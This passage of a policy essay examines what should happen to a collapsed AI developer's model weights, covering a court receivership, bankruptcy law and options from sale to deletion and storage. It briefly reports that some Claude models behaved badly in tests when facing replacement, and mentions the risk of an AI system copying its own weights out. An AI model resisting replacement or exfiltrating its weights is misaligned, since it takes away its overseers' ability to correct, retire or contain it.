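A 2026 case shows how the government can remove an owner's control of a company without nationalising it. Jupiter Systems makes equipment and software for large display walls, and its customers include US defence and intelligence agencies. Suirui, a Chinese-owned company, bought it in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter. When it did not, the Justice Department sued in February 2026.

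On 26 May a federal court in Washington ordered a receiver, an outsider who runs a company on a court's behalf, to take control of Jupiter while the case continued. Suirui lost the power to run Jupiter but kept its ownership, according to *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' account of the first lawsuit to enforce such an order. The court accepted that Chinese control created the danger, without requiring proof that Suirui had misused Jupiter's technology. It found that monitoring or extra time would leave that control in place.

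A receiver with the same powers at an AI developer could freeze the weights, replace the administrators and keep essential staff, whoever owned the shares. The owners could fairly object that they would lose control before a final judgment and might never recover the value of the business. Suirui argued that a receivership would drive away customers and employees. The court decided that national security mattered more, and later said that any harm came largely from the owners' delays.

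The receiver brought no new money. On 17 June it reported that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July, about seven weeks after the court's order. Freshfields thinks the failure to sell voluntarily probably made Jupiter's finances worse. The FDIC could pay Silicon Valley Bank's employees extra from the first weekend. By contrast, a receiver at a bankrupt AI developer could have full authority over the weights but no money to pay the people who guard them.

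This procedure also would not help with most of the breakdowns an AI developer might face. It depended on a presidential order against a foreign owner, and the receiver arrived ten months later. For a company with American owners, a court would need other grounds. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, allows a judge to appoint a custodian when a company's directors are too divided to act. In 2015 a Delaware judge used this power to order the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two owners had fallen out, but the sale was not complete until 2018. The power would not obviously have applied to OpenAI in November 2023, because the four directors who dismissed Altman agreed with one another.

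Wu (2026), in *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, finds a similar gap among defence contractors. Congress wrote bankruptcy law to rescue companies and repay creditors, and separately wrote national security law to keep important work under trusted control. For example, federal law restricts the transfer of a government contract but not the sale of the company that holds it. Wu argues that the remedies come too late, because a contractor's troubles often begin years before it files for bankruptcy, when investors buy it with borrowed money. He proposes reviewing these purchases in advance.

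AI developers' debts may come from long contracts for chips and data centres as well as from buyouts, so Wu's review might miss them, but his point about timing still applies. If a developer pledges its weights as security for a loan and then defaults, the lender may be entitled to seize them before any bankruptcy court is involved. A regulator could reduce that risk by checking, when the developer takes out the loan, whether the lender could keep the weights secure.

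## Proposals for the weights of a failed developer

A lender, judge or receiver who gains control of a failed developer's weights must decide whether to sell them, hand them to a rival developer, give them to the state, publish them, delete them or store them. Each option has supporters, but most were writing about companies that were still operating, and few considered who would carry out their proposal after a collapse.

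### Sale to the highest bidder

If nobody arranges anything else, the weights will probably go to auction, as Character.AI's did. The law firm Spencer Fane says adapted weights and training data are the most valuable assets of many AI companies, but are also hard to sell and "legally radioactive".

The best argument for selling the weights is that it raises money for the people a failed company may owe, including employees, suppliers and possibly people it has harmed. Trout argues that most frontier start-ups could not pay for a very large accident, because their assets are mostly intangible or consist of their staff's skills. The victims of such an accident would also be creditors, and might depend on the sale for any compensation. A buyer who has paid a high price also has a reason to guard the weights, since a leak would destroy much of their value.

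A high bid does not show that the bidder is careful. A company that wants to break into other people's computers might bid more for a model that is good at hacking than a company that wants to repair software would. If the higher bidder were American, CFIUS could not review the purchase.

### Transfer to a rival developer

OpenAI similarly promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

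The clause would be of little use if OpenAI itself failed, because it applies when a rival is close to AGI, not when OpenAI goes bankrupt. "Assisting" might also mean lending researchers or sharing safety work rather than handing over weights.

OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the clause. An earlier strategy post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listed it among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles without repeating the promise or mentioning the charter. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to work at times with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI would no longer step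 aside for a rival. That is probably right in practice, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. OpenAI could easily settle the question by saying whether the clause still applies, and Altman has promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change.

A rival developer would be a safer custodian than most buyers. It already has secure storage and people who know how to test and monitor a frontier model, and it can offer the failed company's staff similar work. However, the transfer would give one company control of more of the most capable models, and might help it develop the next one sooner. The rival may also not want the weights, because it probably has a comparable model, in which case it could hire the best staff and leave nobody to guard the weights.

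### State ownership

In August 2026 the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. They argue that the companies may never be profitable, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse. Many people would still miss the products, so Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two, with the research run like a national laboratory and the computing run like a water or electricity utility. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

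Other supporters of government ownership do not want to wait for a developer to fail. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill that would transfer half the stock of the leading AI companies to the government and give it equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. President Trump said he would look into government stakes, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Altman has said that AGI might be better built as a government project, though he thought this unlikely to happen, according to Futurism's *Insiders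 Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

Shares would give the government little control in a bankruptcy, because shareholders rank behind creditors and the court has to approve any major sale. Half the seats on the board would at least give officials early warning of a collapse. Full ownership would do more to secure the weights, because the state already guards weapons and secrets and could keep a dangerous model locked away without needing to profit from it.

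Opponents doubt that a government would use that power well. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the proposals as the latest version of a demand that accompanies every major new technology. Dolan notes that state ownership could scare off private investors, politicise decisions about AI and leave taxpayers with the losses. Several readers of Schneier's blog said they would not trust the present administration, or any other, with these companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that China may come to regard American developers as part of a national security project, a view that nationalisation would confirm.

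The plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic is weakest on retaining staff. Schneier and Sanders want pay in line with the civil service, and accept that researchers who dislike this will leave. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while Disney expects to spend about $900,000 a year on each person it hired from Character.AI. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that the companies' value lies in their researchers and that models become outdated within months. The government could therefore end up owning old weights that few of its employees understood. Contractors run most US national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service, so hiring contractors to run the nationalised companies would help keep researchers.

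### Public release

The case for publishing a failed developer's weights comes from a wider debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter supporting such models. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

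Publishing the weights would be especially convenient after a collapse because it costs very little and former customers could keep using the model. No company or government would gain sole control, and the copies held by partners would no longer matter.

The main objection to releasing the weights publicly is that nobody can reverse it. Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said that in biology, for example, attackers might move much faster. He wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

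The best way to handle the weights therefore depends on the model. Publishing Character.AI's weights would probably have added little danger, apart from the risk to users' privacy. For more dangerous models, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only vetted researchers download the weights, or use the model in a closed environment without access to them. Both arrangements need another organisation to vet people and run the system, because the failed developer could no longer do so.

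### Voluntary shutdown and deletion

Dickens (2026) argues in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that a leading developer should close and announce that its technology might kill everyone. He doubts this would stop its competitors, but thinks it would make governments take the risk seriously. He does not discuss what would happen to the weights.

A reader commenting on *A frontier AI company should shut down* expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds, and thought everything would go to a government programme or the company with the best political connections. Dickens thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that this would not happen, but said he had not considered it carefully. He added that the government would struggle to build an organisation as good as the leading developers. Another reader answered that the military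 could give the technology to a contractor such as OpenAI.

The objection is serious. Commerce acted against Anthropic three days after a product launch, though it restricted access to the models and did not take them. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, assumes that a government can change the law or use emergency powers if it thinks the stakes are high enough. If the researchers refused to work for the new owner, they would still slow the owner down, but the owner would have the existing model.

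Dickens also suggests that a developer could stop competing and spend everything on safety research and coordination until its money ran out. A developer that followed this literally would be left with a dangerous model and no money to guard it, so it would need to set aside enough to close safely.

Deleting the weights before closing would prevent anyone from seizing them, provided no other copies existed. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues for deletion in an emergency, such as the discovery that a model already on sale is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. He thinks keeping the weights could then be reckless even if the model were switched off, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He had a functioning developer in mind, but his argument is stronger for a collapsing one, which has fewer people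 to prevent a theft.

But deletion, like publication, can't be undone. Researchers would lose the chance to find out why the model was dangerous, and creditors would lose an asset. One of Häggström's readers suggested keeping the weights offline in a maximum-security facility for study and destroying them on a fixed date.

### Long-term storage

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to store weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving every model it has released publicly, and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic wants to be able to study old models and make them available again. Its other reasons are that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that models might conceivably have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through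 the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it may end when a collapse puts the weights in danger. If someone bought Anthropic's shares, the company would continue and the promise would formally remain in place. If a buyer took only the weights in a bankruptcy sale, the promise would not bind that buyer. The promise also does not cover a newly trained model that Anthropic has neither released nor used much.

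In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment but wants Anthropic to find ways to keep old models accessible too. *Model weight preservation* supports the commitment with reservations. Its author doubts that keeping the weights would help a model survive in any sense that matters, any more than keeping a person's DNA would keep that person alive. The author also finds Häggström's objection fairly convincing, and thinks a promise with exceptions for safety would be more believable than an absolute one.

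Storing the weights first makes sense because it leaves every other option open, but somebody has to protect them for as long as they are stored. A custodian could use cryptography to prove from time to time that it still had an intact copy, but not that nobody else had one.

### A developer with two weeks of cash

Suppose a developer has $14 million in cash, spends $1 million a day, and owes its cloud host $60 million. Its newest model, which it has not released, can find and exploit flaws in common software with little human help. The host stores two copies of the model, encrypted with keys that only the developer has. A security company has a third copy for testing. Twenty employees know how to run and protect the model.

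| Option | Copies held by the host and the tester | Staff who can secure the model | Authority to act against creditors | Possible within days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Remain unless the terms of sale deal with them | Come only if the buyer hires them | Bankruptcy court | Only with a buyer who already knows the model |
| Transfer to a rival | Remain unless both companies agree to delete them | Likely to come if the rival wants them | Bankruptcy court, if the price is fair | Hiring yes, transfer probably not |
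| State ownership | Covered only if the government takes or buys them too | Many may leave over pay | Congress, with compensation, or the court if the state buys | Only with money already approved |
| Public release | No longer matter | Not needed to guard the weights | Bankruptcy court, which would probably refuse | Yes |
| Deletion | The tester's copy remains | Needed for a few hours | Bankruptcy court, once the company has filed | Yes, for the developer's own copies |
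| Storage | The tester must delete or lock its copy | A small team must stay | Bankruptcy court, which would probably agree | Yes, if a custodian is ready |

A sale would stall because bidders need time to examine the model. Courts can approve a sale quickly when the buyer is ready. In September 2008 a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' North American business to Barclays within five days of the bankruptcy filing, but Barclays had already studied the business while negotiating to buy the whole firm. A bidder new to this model would need the same 20 people to supervise its tests. An advance like the $7.5 million that Disney paid Character.AI would fund the developer for only about another week.

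A sale to a rival could also be delayed by competition law. The parties to a large merger normally have to wait 30 days for a government review, or 15 in a bankruptcy sale, and the developer's cash will run out a day before even the shorter wait ends. Giving the rival the weights before filing for bankruptcy would avoid the auction, but a bankruptcy court can undo a transfer that an insolvent company made for too little in return in the two years before it filed, and by then the rival's engineers would have studied the model.

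On the first day, the government could forbid a transfer, but that would not pay the 20 employees. Buying the company would take longer. In 2009 the US Treasury financed the purchase of General Motors' main business about 40 days after the company filed for bankruptcy. The money came from a rescue fund that Congress had approved the previous autumn, and no such fund exists for AI developers.

Publishing the weights would be quick enough, and a single employee with access might be able to do it without permission. But no responsible board would publish a model that can break into common software. Creditors would also object, since few buyers would pay for weights that anyone could download.

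The developer could make the host's two copies unreadable without the host's help by destroying its encryption keys, but it would have to persuade the security company to delete the third copy. The host would have reason to object, because selling the model might be its best chance of recovering the $60 million it is owed. Before the bankruptcy filing, the directors could act alone but would risk being sued for destroying the company's main asset. After the filing, they would need a judge's permission.

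Storage would probably have the best chance, because it protects the public and preserves something for the creditors. At Disney's rates, 20 people would cost about $49,000 a day. If the developer closed everything else immediately and the court let it spend all its cash on them, the $14 million would pay them for more than nine months. If it waited ten days, the remaining $4 million would last less than three months. The wages and bills it already owed would shorten both periods.

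Even then, someone has to take the weights. The unpaid host could refuse, and no other custodian has agreed to take them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends settling such matters in advance, through contracts that specify what happens if a developer restructures or withdraws. It also recommends that cloud providers, insurers and investors require outside supervision as a condition of doing business. It acknowledges that contracts are least binding when they are most needed, and that laws will be needed for companies that refuse to cooperate.

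The creditors would also want storage to end soon. If models lose most of their value within months, every week of waiting reduces what a buyer will pay. The public would benefit from a longer delay, because software companies could use it to repair the flaws that the model exploits. A judge who approved storage would therefore have to decide at the start how long it should last and who could extend it.
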